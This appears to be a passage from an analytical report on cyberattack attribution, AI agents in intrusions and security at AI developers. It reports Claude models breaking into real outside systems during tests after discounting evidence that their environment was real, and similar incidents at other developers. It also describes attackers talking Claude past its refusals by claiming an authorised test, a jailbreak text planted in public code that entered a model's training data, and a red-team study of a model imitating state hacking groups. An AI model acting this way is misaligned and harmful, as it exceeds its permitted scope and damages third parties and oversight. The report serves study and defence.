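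Governments often accuse a company rather than the ministry they believe it works for. In August 2025 agencies from more than a dozen countries blamed three Chinese technology companies for spying on infrastructure around the world, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. The evidence against the company may be stronger, since its name is on contracts and rented servers. The company may have foreign customers and bank accounts that sanctions can reach, and accusing it does less damage to relations between governments. But readers can easily mistake an accusation against a contractor for proof that a ministry gave the orders.

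Officials can also make an accusation anonymously. About two weeks after the Olympic attack, unnamed American officials told the Washington Post that the GRU had carried it out and tried to make it look like North Korea's work. The formal charges came more than two and a half years later. Anonymity lets officials warn the public or pressure a rival without committing their government to a response. It also lets them promote a policy or attack a colleague without having to defend what they said.

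In this case the later charges supported the officials' account, but often no further evidence appears. Repetition can then make a claim look better supported than it is. CNAS (2025), for example, wrote that Chinese diplomats had "reportedly" admitted infiltrating American infrastructure. This seems to refer to the Geneva meeting, which the public knows about mainly from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

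The United States makes far more public accusations than most countries. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, compared 164 official accusations from four countries: 109 from the United States, 32 from Germany, 17 from Australia and six from Japan. A count of accusations therefore reflects how readily countries accuse others as much as it reflects who is carrying out attacks.

### An American indictment and a Chinese accusation

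In May 2014 the United States charged serving members of a foreign military with hacking American companies for the first time. The five defendants were officers of Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, which Mandiant had already exposed. On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. Communications, finance, electricity and defence all depend on the centre, according to *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025).

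The ministry said that the NSA had broken into employees' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. It did not name the brand (Fortune, 2025). It said the intruders then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers in 2023, and attacked its internal networks with 42 tools between August 2023 and June 2024. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a technical report, which Huanqiu reproduced in *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*.

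| Question | American indictment, 2014 | Chinese accusation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was accused? | Five officers of a particular military unit | The NSA, but no individuals |
| What did they allegedly take? | Trade secrets and other data from six organisations | Data from more than ten employees' phones and from the centre's computers |
| What technical evidence did the accuser publish? | Few details | Descriptions of tools, some server addresses and a comparison with NSA software |
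| Did anyone else support it? | Mandiant's report, 15 months earlier | No ally or private company, according to The Record |
| What did the accused government reply? | China denied it | The NSA neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Did a court test it? | A grand jury approved the charges, but there has been no trial | No |

Critics often say that Chinese accusations contain no evidence. The Record originally said this about the time centre accusation too, then corrected its article to acknowledge the technical report. CNCERT published more forensic detail than the American indictment did. The indictment was more specific about people and victims, and Mandiant's earlier report gave outsiders much of the technical evidence that the indictment lacked.

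A grand jury, like the judge who approved the QTFY seizure, provides only a limited check, and the prosecutors must have known that a trial was unlikely.

CNCERT's attribution to the NSA depends mainly on similarities between tools. It found that one tool worked like DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, and shared much of its code. Another hid in the same part of Windows as software from the Equation Group, researchers' name for hackers they connect to the NSA. But a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published DanderSpritz on 14 April 2017, according to Antiy, a Chinese security company. Documentation on how it worked was public by that May, as the references in Malpedia's *DanderSpritz* show, so a skilled impostor could have used the platform.

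Some details make an impostor less likely. CNCERT says that the tool's components dated from 2016 to 2018 and that its developers had improved on the leaked version of DanderSpritz. If some components really were older than the leak, their developers must have had DanderSpritz before the public did. Dates are easy to forge, but substantially improving someone else's software takes more work than copying it.

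The working hours are weaker evidence. The ministry said the attacks often came late at night or early in the morning in Beijing, which is roughly the afternoon in Washington. But any intruder might prefer to work while the centre's staff were asleep. CNCERT also lists two thefts at 9 a.m. in Beijing, which is 9 p.m. the previous day in Washington.

The two Chinese accounts also differ slightly. The ministry dates the first use of the stolen passwords to 18 April 2023, while CNCERT gives 11 April. CNCERT also describes the campaign as ending in June 2024 but lists a theft in July. Like the odd dates in the American advisory on distillation, these discrepancies look more like carelessness than fabrication.

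Some outside evidence supports the first stage of China's account. CNCERT connects the phone break-ins to Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' devices and made public in June 2023. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible. Russia's FSB blamed the United States, but it has its own reasons to do so.

The NSA's response provides little evidence for or against the accusation. It responded similarly about another institution in Xi'an, Northwestern Polytechnical University. When a researcher in Australia compiled the Chinese evidence on that case, an NSA official criticised China's hacking but did not deny the accusation, according to The Washington Times (2025).

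Both accusers had political reasons to speak when they did. The Justice Department announced its charges while the two governments were preparing for a presidential summit. The Chinese ministry complained in its statement about American sanctions and prosecutions. CyberScoop pointed out in *China’s spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack* that the ministry did not reveal when it had discovered the intruders. DGAP, a German think tank, argues that China now answers accusations with competing stories. Political motives are a good reason to examine the evidence carefully, but not to assume that the evidence is false.

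China has also begun to accuse individuals. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games (Chen, Master and Lee, 2025, *China accuses US of launching ‘advanced’ cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). Naming people makes an accusation more specific, but its reliability still depends on the evidence connecting them to the attacks.

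On the public evidence, the NSA is a plausible suspect in the time centre case, perhaps the most likely one, but China has not proved that it was responsible. The case against Unit 61398 is stronger because a private company had independently traced its activity and prosecutors could connect it to particular people.

The Chinese ministry's claim that the NSA was preparing sabotage is harder to support. CNCERT describes stolen data, exploration of internal networks and an attempt to attack the timing system, but intruders might explore such a system to spy on it or to damage it later. American agencies had a somewhat better argument that Volt Typhoon's intrusions into water utilities were preparation for sabotage, because water utilities are a much less obvious target for ordinary espionage than a time service with military uses.

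## Attribution when AI agents carry out the intrusion

Investigators recognise hacking groups partly by their habits, such as the tools they prefer, the order in which they search a network and the mistakes they repeat. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and choose its own next step, has habits too, but they come from its training and the software around it. If a Russian intelligence service, a Chinese contractor and a lone criminal all use the same agent, their intrusions may look much the same. The agent can also read a public description of a well-known group and copy the group's methods, which used to take a skilled team.

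Investigators may blame nobody if attackers' habits converge and they can't tell them apart, or blame the wrong state if one attacker imitates another. Either outcome would weaken deterrence. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an aggressor is "only deterred if they think they might get caught". They point out that nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack, because satellites would detect the launch. They fear that AI will make some other attacks impossible to attribute with confidence, but they offer no test of this.

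### One model posing as five groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports an experiment on both problems. APT, short for advanced persistent threat, is the security industry's term for a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 play five of these groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44, which Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence; the Chinese group APT41; and North Korea's Lazarus. They based each role on the group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

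The model attacked two test networks. One resembled a technology company's, and the other, a military training scenario, represented a healthcare provider and a government agency. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack. Across 20 trials, every "group" attacked each network twice, once against a defender running Opus 4.6 and once against one running a smaller model. On the company network, the attacker took over between two and 12 machines in each of the ten trials. The researchers count all ten trials on the military network as defended or drawn, although in one the attacker took two machines after the defender had stopped working.

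On the company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the researchers observed appeared in the profile of the group the model was playing. The count was 33 of 41 techniques for APT29 and 21 of 38 for Lazarus.

These percentages measure how many of the techniques the model used appear in a group's profile, so an intruder who used only two techniques, both of them in the profile, would score 100%. The model used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in a group's profile that the test networks made possible. The researchers did not ask any investigators to guess who was responsible, so the 80% figure for APT29 does not show how often an investigator would have blamed that group.

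Many techniques are also common to several groups. The profiles of APT28, APT29 and APT41 all include guessing passwords, attacking internet-facing servers and copying stored credentials, so a model that did these things would resemble all three. A better test of imitation would make two comparisons that the headline figure leaves out: whether each trial matched its assigned group more closely than it matched the other four, and whether it matched that group more closely than did a trial in which the model wasn't told to imitate any group.

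The results are better evidence of convergence. All 20 trials began with the same few techniques, whichever group the model was playing, and differences appeared only once it was deep inside the company network. In eight of the ten trials on that network, it took over the defender's security software, a technique that none of the five profiles mentions. Balassone and colleagues conclude both that false flags become "trivially accessible" and that the model's traces "bear little resemblance" to the groups it was playing, but the second conclusion fits their data better.

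Twenty trials is also a very small sample. The researchers ran each combination of group, network and defender only once, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance. They used one attacking model and one set of agent software, though a preliminary check with other software gave similar percentages for two of the groups. Opus also wrote the first analysis of the logs, and a person then checked that analysis.

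The paper declares no competing interests, but several of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI for cybersecurity and made both the agent software and the smaller defender. Another works for the company that supplied the networks. Companies like these gain when customers fear AI attackers. However, the paper also reports that Alias Robotics' defender did worse than Opus on the company network, losing an average of 9.8 machines per trial, about twice as many as Opus did.

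The experiment also left out most of the evidence that is hard to fake. The model built no custom malware, and a test network has no suppliers, payments or officials with messages to intercept. For example, Lumen's *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) describes how its researchers tracked the supplier behind QTRouter for a year by studying its infrastructure. An impostor who copied the techniques of QTRouter's users would still have lacked access to the relay network. The experiment is a good reason to give less weight to techniques alone, but attribution usually draws on other evidence too.

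### Real attackers who look alike

Real attackers have started to use similar methods too. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns in Latin America with "strikingly similar tactics". In one, hackers used an AI agent to break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. In the other, found by the company in April 2026, hackers attacked financial organisations in Brazil. Both groups used many of the same tools and connected their agents to victims' networks in the same way, so the researchers first suspected a link. They now track the groups separately, mainly because one left Spanish text and the other Portuguese. This is weak evidence that the groups are different, since an AI model can write in either language. Trend Micro says the relationship is unknown and the overlap may be a coincidence.

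Several attackers can also use the same software to run their agents, so, as with QTRouter, recognising the tool does not identify the user. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* covers seven incidents and three actors, including an automated extortion scheme and a Chinese-speaking operator who used the same agent framework to search for vulnerabilities.

AI can also make one group look like several. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes how a group that the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite used AI to expand its collection of malware. Bitdefender found seven families of remote-access programs, five of them previously undocumented. Uren expects AI to make it much harder to link attacks to one another for attribution. But Bitdefender connected all seven families to one group, which it judged with medium confidence to have links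 to China.

### The intrusion in Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream published an account of a "near-autonomous" attack on the Taiwanese government. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), up to eight agents at a time carried out 12 waves of attacks over about four days in early July. They mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The system then moved on to a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and energy companies.

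The agents changed their methods during the operation without waiting for a person, but calling it "fully autonomous" is an exaggeration. Taiwan's digital ministry described a combination of conventional hacking and AI agents. Dream said that a system this effective needs careful human adjustment, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

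Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry attributed the attack only to hackers overseas, and Kurier's *Taiwan* (2026) notes that the ministry did not mention China. This caution is unusual for a government that, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), often complains of Chinese "hybrid warfare". Dream did not confirm who was responsible either. Its main published clue is that the attackers' files used Simplified Chinese, standard in mainland China, for internal reports and Traditional Chinese, standard in Taiwan, for analysis of the targets. This suggests that the operator reads Chinese, but anyone can ask a model to write its reports in Simplified Chinese.

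Some other clues become weaker when an agent carries out the intrusion. Agents can run day and night, so the timing of their activity may no longer show the operator's office hours. The choice of targets is also weaker evidence of the sponsor's aims. When people choose to target nuclear safety and energy organisations, it suggests that someone wanted information about those fields or planned to disrupt them. An agent might have reached the same organisations because it kept looking for more systems with the same weaknesses.

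### Whose model the attacker uses

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign it had detected that September. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Uren calls the hacking "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful" and thinks it looked like an experiment to see how AI could help China's Ministry of State Security.

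Anthropic had an unusual source of evidence because the attackers worked through its servers. Such a provider can see what users ask for, when they work and how their accounts are connected. But Anthropic did not publish the evidence that led it to blame the Chinese state, so outsiders can't check its judgement. Its records are also better evidence of who used an account than of who gave that person orders. If the account came from a grey-market reseller, its registration details may identify only the reseller.

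Lee, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind those models do not report misuse. Much of Lee's argument concerns research by the Taiwanese company TeamT5. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The company could not always identify the model used, but said DeepSeek's models were popular. Lee also quotes TeamT5's chief analyst, who told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails".

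The doubling may have causes other than AI, and TeamT5 sells intelligence about such threats. More important for attribution, TeamT5 could label the attackers as state-affiliated even when it did not know which model they had used. An investigator may be able to identify only the group or only the model.

Five cases help to test Lee's argument.

| Case | Model | Main source of evidence | Suspected attacker |
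|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's records | Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Mexican government bodies, 2025–26 | Claude | A server the attackers left exposed | Spanish speakers |
| Asian governments and financial firms, 2026 | Claude and DeepSeek | 13 servers in Hong Kong | Chinese hackers |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Not identified | An archive the attackers left online | Probably a Chinese speaker |
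| Groups tracked by TeamT5 | DeepSeek and others, some not identified | TeamT5's research | Chinese state-affiliated groups |

Only the 2025 campaign fits the argument well. In the third case in the table, reported in SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Hunt.io found stolen code and the operators' logs on the hackers' servers, which showed that the hackers had used both Claude and DeepSeek. In Mexico, Trend Micro learned about Claude's role from the attackers' exposed conversations with it. Claude often refused requests that named a government target, but the hackers eventually persuaded it that they were running an authorised test. Using an American model therefore does not guarantee that its provider will be the one to expose the attack. Attackers who use a Chinese model can also be exposed. *Chinese Hacker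 Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that outside researchers uncovered a Chinese-speaking attacker's use of DeepSeek.

The Taiwan case is a poor test either way because it is unclear which model the hackers used. CyberScoop writes that they used open-source models, but according to Lee, Dream could not determine which model they used. The two agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, are open source but can also run on closed models.

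Lee's argument also combines two problems. When hackers send requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek can see them and may choose not to report them. When they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer can see the requests, even if the model is American, like those OpenAI has released.

AI agents can also produce evidence that human hackers rarely leave. The attackers in Mexico had their agent record its work so that it could resume later. The archive that Dream found in the Taiwan case held nearly 1,400 files. Such records can show what an operator told the agent to do, though they are unlikely to include a ministry's instructions to the operator. They also became available because the attackers failed to secure their own servers. Lee's worry is most justified for a disciplined intelligence service that runs an open-weight model privately, since it might leave neither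 a provider's records nor an exposed archive.

China faces the same problem. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not claim that anyone had used them against China. If an American agency used them this way, the best records of the operation might be on American servers, where Beijing would have little hope of seeing them. American developers have published reports on Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers, but none is known to have exposed an operation by its own government.

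### Intrusions by developers' own agents

An agent can also break into a real system by mistake. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

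Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered a real company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

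A victim who discovers such an intruder before the developer reports it could easily suspect a foreign service. The address it connects from may help distinguish the two, because an agent that has strayed outside a test will probably connect from the developer's own servers or a cloud provider, whereas spies usually hide behind relays. Later events may be more useful. A testing accident becomes much less likely if the intruder stays for months, returns after the victim has removed it, or takes data that someone later uses. A short intrusion in which nobody uses the data is harder to classify, because a spy may also leave early or keep the stolen data secret.

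The developer's logs could settle many cases, since they should contain both the instructions and the agent's actions, but the developer is the suspect and could edit them. An independent laboratory could also give the same model the same instructions in a closed network and see whether it tries to break out. But a model may behave differently each time, so a failure to reproduce the intrusion would not prove that the developer was lying.

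Even genuine logs might not show what the sponsor intended. Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to "find out as much as possible" about a rival's new model, gives it hacking tools and leaves it connected to the internet. The service never orders a break-in, but it can reasonably expect one. It is acting like a government that hires contractors and asks them few questions, except that the agent cannot later testify about what the service wanted.

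Generous and colleagues also raise the possibility of an AI that has escaped human control, which threats of retaliation might not deter. The 2026 accidents fall well short of that, because the models were still working on tasks people had given them.

### "Our agent did it"

An accused government could cite these accidents to claim that an AI agent exceeded its instructions. Because the accidents really happened, that claim is more believable now than it would have been a few years ago. Even an implausible denial could be useful if the victim's leaders already wanted to avoid a confrontation.

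But a government that makes this excuse admits that the agent was its own, whereas a government denying an operation usually rejects any connection with it. The victim can then ask for the logs, compensation and proof that the stolen data has been deleted. An intelligence service that still hopes to stay anonymous would do better to say nothing. The excuse would also become less convincing each time a government used it, and it could hardly explain an operation that lasted for years or used a chain of hijacked devices.

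Claiming that an AI agent exceeded its instructions would not necessarily remove a state's legal responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do in their official role, even when they exceed their instructions. A ministry whose AI agent went too far could deny that it meant to attack, but not that the act was the state's. The excuse works better if a private company ran the agent, because international law makes it much harder to hold a state responsible for its proxies. A government that wanted to use the excuse would therefore have another reason to work through contractors.

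The reverse mistake, taking an accident for a state operation, may be more dangerous. If an American developer's agent accidentally entered a Chinese AI company's training systems, Beijing would have good reason to suspect the NSA, and a true explanation would be hard to distinguish from a cover story. The two governments could use the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026, but a message would help only if the recipient believed it. A developer that reports such an accident within days and shares its logs will be more credible than one that waits three months, as OpenAI did in Australia.

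## Counterintelligence inside AI companies

An AI developer that cannot tell which government sent an intruder can still make itself harder to steal from. Most of that work is security, which means fixing weaknesses regardless of who might exploit them. Encrypting a laptop, for example, protects its data from a Chinese intelligence officer as well as from an ordinary thief. Counterintelligence starts from a particular adversary and involves working out what it wants, whom it has approached, and whether the company can catch or mislead it.

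If a "consultant" offers an engineer money for a talk, a security team might remind staff of the rules on outside work. A counterintelligence team would also check whether the same consultant had contacted anyone else on the engineer's project, since that would show what the adversary was after. Companies are better equipped for security than for counterintelligence, because they control their own networks and buildings but cannot tap a foreign officer's phone or arrest anyone.

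### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
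| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Approval by more than one person, device sweeps, decoys |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
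| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. Whether a developer needs SL5 therefore depends on how much a rival state wants its models. An attack can also cost less than the budgets suggest, because a state can cheaply reuse hacking tools it already has.

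RAND's security levels are based on expert judgement, not on full-scale trial attacks. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also assumed that the thief is a foreign government working in secret. A company will find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government is willing to use its powers at home.

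RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The weights, except for copies that serve customers, would have to stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Everyone who entered the site would need supervision, guards would routinely inspect devices, and nearly all hardware and software would have to come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Copies that serve customers are the hardest to protect because they need some connection to the internet. RAND recommended developing hardware that would run a model without releasing its weights, and specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked such hardware among the ten most important priorities in 2026.

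*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the idea into 43 requirements and aims for protection against leading states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare.

### Where developers stand in 2026

No independent assessor has publicly confirmed that a leading developer has reached a particular RAND level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the developers' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A developer that allowed this would not even meet RAND's benchmark for SL2.

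Anthropic has been the most specific. In May 2025 it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop the most sophisticated insiders or state operations. Its 2026 policy mentions SL4, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. It dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, but did not lower its existing protections. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company's security must now cover insider threats, and that Anthropic recommends the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

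OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as its public account of model security under Californian and European rules. Because the law requires OpenAI to publish this account, outsiders can hold the company to it, but publication does not show that the controls work.

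The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend protection based on what a model can do. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help to hackers or weapon-makers, and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and do not show what level Google has reached.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could also use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors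 took no model weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

These disclosures show that a company can have a detailed policy and still miss an intrusion for weeks. Anthropic's competitors may have had similar failures and not disclosed them, so the disclosures are not evidence that Anthropic is less secure.

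In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that AI companies lack the security and oversight expected of defence contractors. That seems fair, though defence rules do not always prevent espionage. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers who stole data on military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors.

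### Stopping weights and methods from leaving

The simplest protection against recruited insiders is to let fewer people handle the weights. Some specialists RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number to the low tens, but others thought this impractical or unnecessary. A company can partly avoid this dispute by giving researchers software that lets them run and study a model without copying its weights.

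Two-person approval means one employee cannot open the weights until another agrees. A thief must then deceive or recruit a colleague, who might report the attempt. The safeguard fails if people approve requests without reading them. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its weights needed more than one person's approval, and Anthropic said the same of its own weights in 2025.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the company time to notice. But a popular service may send its customers several megabytes of text every second. If the company raised the limit to four megabytes per second to allow for this, a thief could copy the same model in less than six days. This helps explain why RAND's specialists argued fiercely about whether such limits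 are worth having. The limits do nothing to protect a training method, because a thief could send out a ten-page description of one in a fraction of a second.

To protect methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, which restrict each project's secrets to the people working on it. They propose five levels that parallel RAND's. At the second, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. The third adds code names, membership lists and monitoring of information moving between projects. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and at the fifth, nobody may work in two of the most secret compartments at once. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI already used something similar. While the company was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

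An internal AI coding assistant that can read every project may undermine compartments by repeating one team's secrets to another. A company therefore has to restrict its assistants' access as well as its employees'.

### Checking equipment, data, staff and customers

Hardware checks protect against a supplier that a foreign service secretly controls, as the CIA and the BND controlled Crypto AG. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires experts to examine the code built into devices instead of trusting the manufacturer. It also calls for confidential computing, in which the chip protects data while processing it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the weights. In 2024, RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for full use.

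Device sweeps look for bugs and other unauthorised equipment. RAND includes routine sweeps at SL3, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add sensors for hidden radio transmitters at their fourth level. A recorder that only stores sound doesn't transmit, so finding one like the device at OpenAI requires a physical search. Searching people as they leave might catch whoever comes back to collect the recorder.

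Records of where training data came from help defend against sabotage, which RAND's levels do not cover. If a model starts behaving oddly, engineers can trace which files changed, when, and under whose account. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends combining these records with filters for poisoned text and logs that nobody can alter. The records are most useful when someone tampers with a company's own files, and less so for text from the public web, where the record may be accurate and the author still malicious. The paper gives the example of a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text into public code repositories. That text later became part of DeepSeek-R1's training data, and users could then exploit it to get around the model's safety rules.

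Staff vetting is meant to stop a foreign service from placing someone in a job. It does little to stop the service from recruiting an honest employee later, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add continuing checks. Their third level includes software that learns each employee's usual behaviour and reports large changes. Their fourth requires holidays and job rotation for people with unusual powers, because a replacement may notice something the regular employee has been hiding.

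AI companies use customer checks and traffic monitoring to counter distillation. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had built software to recognise distillation traffic and had tightened checks on the types of account that distillers often abused. Google reported the same month that it had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting Gemini's hidden reasoning, and that it had reduced the risk during the campaign. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted every operation in its latest threat report and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

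These are the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's suggest that its checks were better at detecting distillation than at preventing it. The huge campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba-affiliated operators began in April, two months after Anthropic announced the tighter checks. Resellers with fake identity documents can get past a check at registration, so the company has to keep monitoring what customers do.

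### Decoys and false information

A *honeypot* is a fake server, account or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. For example, a security team might create a folder named after an unreleased model and get an alert if anyone opens it. This alert is more informative than most because ordinary work would rarely trigger it. RAND includes honeypots at SL3.

In a *canary trap*, each recipient gets a slightly different version of a document, so a leaked copy points to the person who received it. Two possible wordings at each of ten places in a text give 1,024 versions. Elon Musk, who later founded the AI developer xAI, has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending emails that looked identical but had different patterns of one or two spaces between sentences.

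A thief can remove such marks by asking an AI model to rewrite the text. Changes to the content are harder to remove, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest slightly altering training recipes or settings. But employees might follow a false recipe and waste an expensive training run. A company would have to keep false versions away from people who need the real one and from its own AI assistants, which might repeat them as fact.

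A company can plant false information to mislead a rival as well as to expose a leak. Once it knows that an employee is passing secrets to the rival, it could give that employee a plausible training method that does not work. The rival would lose time and might doubt the genuine material it already had. The deception could fail if the rival tested the method on a small model first.

Anthropic appears to have built a decoy against rivals who train models on its traffic. In March 2026 it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Programmers who read the code found a setting that made Anthropic's servers add fake tools to the model's instructions, apparently so that anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would train it on false examples. The code does not show how often Anthropic used the setting or whether it fooled anyone.

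There is no comparable evidence of decoys aimed at employees or foreign services. This is only weak evidence that companies don't use them, because announcing a decoy would spoil it. Even the possibility of a decoy can be useful. The American advisory described distillers who already checked for deliberately bad answers, which must have taken them some time and money.

### An engineer with legitimate access

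Suppose a foreign service is paying an engineer who helps train an AI company's next model. The engineer can run jobs on the computers that hold the weights and knows the training method from daily work. The table shows what each measure would probably do in this case.

| Measure | If the engineer tries to copy the weights | If the engineer passes on the method |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model but cannot copy it | Prevents a direct copy | No effect |
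| Two-person approval | Prevents it unless a colleague is deceived or recruited | No effect on what the engineer already knows |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows it, so that others may detect it | No effect |
| Compartments | Little effect, because the engineer belongs to the project | Prevents access to other projects' methods |
| Monitoring of unusual behaviour | May detect a large or odd transfer | May detect mass downloads, but not ordinary reading |
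| Search at the exit | May detect a storage drive | May detect papers, but not memories |
| Decoy file | Detects it if the engineer opens the file | Detects a search for other teams' secrets |
| Canary trap | No effect | May identify the engineer after the document leaks |
| Access logs | Document who opened the weights | Document who read a file, not who talked about it |

A company has a fairly good chance of stopping an engineer from stealing the weights, because the engineer must move a very large file through systems the company controls. If the company's barriers are independent, an engineer with a 30% chance of getting past each of three has less than a 3% chance of getting past them all. In practice, a single mistake may open several barriers at once, such as letting one administrator's account both approve requests and switch off the monitoring.

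Access controls can do very little to stop an engineer from sharing a method they remember. The engineer can explain it in conversation, and the logs will show only ordinary work. Even when an employee copies files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, the logs may serve mainly as evidence afterwards.

The company therefore has the best chance of protecting the method through counterintelligence before the engineer agrees to help. An engineer who reports a strange consulting offer gives the company a name, an email address and a list of questions that somebody wants answered. The security team can then warn colleagues and decide whether to contact the FBI. But the engineer won't report the offer if they expect to be fired for having answered the first email.

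### Slower research and suspicion by nationality

RAND's lower security levels are mostly good practice and cost little, but the higher ones could change how people work. At their fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would forbid remote work on protected methods, restrict travel, and consider housing staff on site. The specialists they consulted mostly accepted that such measures would be expensive and that strong security might need them, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth protecting this way.

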